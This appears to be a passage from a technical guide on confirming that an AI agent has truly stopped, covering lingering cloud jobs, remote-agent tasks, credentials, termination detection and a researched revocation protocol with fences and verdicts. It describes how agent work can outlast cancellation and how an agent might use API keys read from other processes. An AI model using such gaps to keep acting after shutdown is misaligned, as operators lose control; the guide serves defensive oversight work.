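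Cloudflare's agents can end up in the same position. When the platform removes an agent from memory, it abandons any open web requests but keeps the agent's schedules. The service receiving a request may already have accepted it. Cloudflare's sample agent has a field for an external job's ID in its stored state, but this doesn't help if the agent loses the response before it learns the ID. For jobs that an agent accepts itself, Cloudflare offers a function that uses an identifier to recognise repeated requests, stores the job's status and provides a way to cancel it.

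### Tasks given to a remote agent

A *remote agent* runs on another system, often in a different organisation. Other agents commonly send it work through a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which defines messages for tasks, status updates and results. If the calling agent's tool stores the task ID that the remote agent returns, the operator can use that ID to check the task's status and request cancellation.

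Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that cancellation under A2A is only an attempt. The same is true of tasks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools. A remote agent may acknowledge a cancellation request while a message it sent earlier is still in a queue or its own subtasks are still running.

The operator normally can't read the remote system's records, so they need its owner to give them the final status of the task and everything it started. If the owner can't, the task should stay on the list as uncertain. A developer can reduce the problem by using only remote agents that report their subtasks and accept a deadline, though the deadline's reliability depends on the system that enforces it.

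### Credentials that expire

Short-lived credentials limit how long forgotten work can start anything new. If P's key expires after 15 minutes and nothing renews it, the provider should then reject P's requests. Revoking a key can be faster. In all six of *Nexus*'s revocation tests, the agent completed a read, someone withdrew the permission it had used, and the platform blocked its next write.

J would probably keep running after the key expired, since the provider checked the key when it accepted the job. Zhu and Wang describe other ways access can outlast a key. The agent may have used the key to create another one, and a service may rely on an earlier approval instead of checking again.

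The agent may also have used keys that nobody gave it. Under all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, one process could read another's environment variables, which can include API keys, if both ran as the same user. The operator should therefore replace every key that the agent's user account could read.

### Why several empty lists do not prove that nothing is left

Suppose the operator has stopped W and P but not J, and J sends Temporal a request to start a new workflow when it finishes:

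| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The operator lists the agent's open workflows in Temporal and finds none. |
| 10:00:01 | J finishes and sends its request. |
| 10:00:02 | The operator lists the agent's jobs at the provider and finds none. |
| 10:00:03 | Temporal receives the request and starts the workflow. |

Both lists were correct, but the agent had not stopped. Checking both systems at exactly 10:00:02 would not have helped, because J had already finished and its request had not yet reached Temporal. Checking the provider first would catch this case but miss work that moves from Temporal to the provider.

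Computer scientists call this problem *termination detection*. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980. In their model, one process starts a computation by sending messages to others. An idle process becomes active only when it receives a message, and it can then send messages of its own. The computation has terminated when every process is idle and no message is in transit.

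Their algorithm requires an acknowledgement for every message:

1. Each process counts the messages it has sent for which it has no acknowledgement yet.
2. When a message wakes an idle process, that process treats the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement.
3. It acknowledges any other messages immediately.
4. Once it is idle and its own count is zero, it acknowledges the message that woke it.
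5. When the first process is idle and its count is zero, the whole computation has terminated.

A message in transit hasn't been acknowledged, so its sender's count of unacknowledged messages is above zero. The sender can't yet send the acknowledgement its parent is waiting for. The same holds for every process up to the first one, so the first process can't announce termination too early.

A Temporal workflow that waits for all its activities and children before closing follows much the same rule. If every workflow under R did this, R's completion would show that the whole task tree had finished. R's completion would not show this if a parent abandoned a child, or if an activity started something and returned without waiting for it, as A1's activity did with P.

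The algorithm also requires every system to take part, and background processes and cloud providers do not normally send such acknowledgements. Even if they did, Zhu and Wang note that a schedule or a valid credential can still cause something to happen later, when all processes are idle. The algorithm only detects termination, so it can wait forever for an agent that doesn't finish.

### Ending the agent's authority instead

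Zhu and Wang propose a different test. Instead of asking whether everything is idle, they ask whether the permission originally given to the agent can still cause a new effect. They call this permission the *authorization root*, which is not the same as the root workflow. When it can no longer cause a new effect and the services have accounted for earlier work, the agent has reached *root-scoped quiescence*. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

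1. **Make the cut.** A permanent ledger retires the agent's current authorization. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on new permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services that the agent's work could reach and the list of messages already sent between them.
2. **Install a fence at each service.** The fence is a rule that rejects any new action under the retired authorization. A service may still accept such an action after the cut if its fence isn't in place yet, but it has to provide a receipt for each one.
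3. **Account for existing work.** After installing its fence, each service lists the agent's remaining tasks, timers, credentials and reservations and reports what has happened to each.
4. **Match the messages.** Every message on the fixed list needs exactly one outcome: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. The protocol matches individual messages instead of comparing totals, so a duplicate can't hide a missing one.
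5. **Give a verdict.**

In the earlier example, a fence at Temporal would reject J's request at 10:00:03. The operator would not have to guess how long a message might take to arrive, because a late message could not start anything.

The protocol has three verdicts:

| Verdict | Zhu and Wang's name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Quiescent | every service has a fence, and the protocol has accounted for all work and messages |
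| Not stopped | Not-Quiescent | someone has found work or a message that can still have an effect |
| Cannot tell | Indeterminate | nobody has found such work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory |

If any work is still live, the verdict is "not stopped", even if other services have not answered. A verdict of "cannot tell" never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. If a service offers neither a complete list of work nor a fence, the verdict has to remain "cannot tell", because a situation where an effect is still to come could look the same from outside as one where none is.

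The protocol also covers work that several people or agents have authorised. Suppose R's owner and the pricing team have both approved a forecast. If either approval is enough, the forecast can continue after the protocol has explicitly moved it to the pricing team's authorisation. If it needs both, it has to stop. Cancelling everything connected with R would stop the forecast in either case.

The verdict "stopped" doesn't undo anything. If the agent sent an email before the fence was in place, the recipient still has it.

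### How well the protocol has been tested

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 small cases on one computer. In the main comparison, a separate worker process reported that it had scheduled an action. The test program then sent a cancellation, waited for the worker's acknowledgement, and let the worker submit the action anyway.

| What the test program did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
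|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and made the cut, without a fence | 1 | accepted |
| Cancelled the work, made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | rejected in both |

The worker had scheduled the action before any of these steps, so the fence explains the difference. Two more cases checked that a fence still worked after a restart and when another process had started with old information. Others checked that missing evidence led to "cannot tell" and that a message in transit led to "not stopped". All 17 cases had the outcome the researchers had specified beforehand. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 and rejected 44 records in which the researchers had planted errors.

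These tests were small and used no real provider. The action only wrote a harmless record to a local file, and names such as A2A only labelled parts of the simulation. The results are good evidence that the program follows the protocol, and they show clearly that a late effect can get through even after a cancellation is acknowledged. They don't show that a cloud provider could install such a fence or produce a complete list of the agent's work. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped", assuming that every route to an outside effect passes through a service on the list.

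An organisation can build part of this with existing tools. Khan's approval program, SoundGate, can also reject effects after a cancellation, and it added about a millisecond per write in his tests. SoundGate can force network traffic to pass through it, but a malicious tool could still use other channels, such as shared files, unless the organisation blocks those separately. Revoking the agent's credentials is a cruder method. It works at services that check credentials on every request, but it can also stop other programs that use the same credentials.

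### The verdict for the running example

Before the operator deals with the outside work, the verdict is "not stopped", because four of the 14 items are still running. The operator can then proceed in this order:

1. Revoke the credentials that B's activity, W, P and J could use to start more work, and end the worker process that runs B's activity.
2. Cancel W and everything it has started, and terminate whatever remains.
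3. Kill P's control group or container.
4. Cancel J and wait until the provider shows a final status.
5. List the agent's work in all three places again: Temporal, the worker's machine and the provider's account.

The operator revokes the credentials first so that nothing can use them to start new work while the old work is being stopped. If W or P needs a credential to clean up, the operator has to leave that one in place for longer and check afterwards what it was used for.

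| Item | After cancelling the task tree | After dealing with the outside work | Evidence for the later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten items already stopped | stopped | stopped | closed workflows, and activities that confirmed the cancellation |
| B's activity | not stopped | stopped | its worker process has ended |
| W | not stopped | stopped | Temporal shows W and its descendants as closed, and none of their activities is still running |
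| P | not stopped | stopped | its control group or container is empty |
| J | not stopped | stopped | the provider shows a final status |
| **Known items stopped** | **10 of 14** | **14 of 14** | |
| **Verdict on the whole agent** | **not stopped** | **stopped or cannot tell** | depends on what else the agent could reach |

The last verdict depends mainly on P. If P ran in a container that could reach only Temporal and one provider account, and both now reject the agent's requests, the operator can record the agent as stopped. If P had an open internet connection, it could have started work at a service nobody has checked, so the verdict is "cannot tell", even though all 14 known items have stopped.
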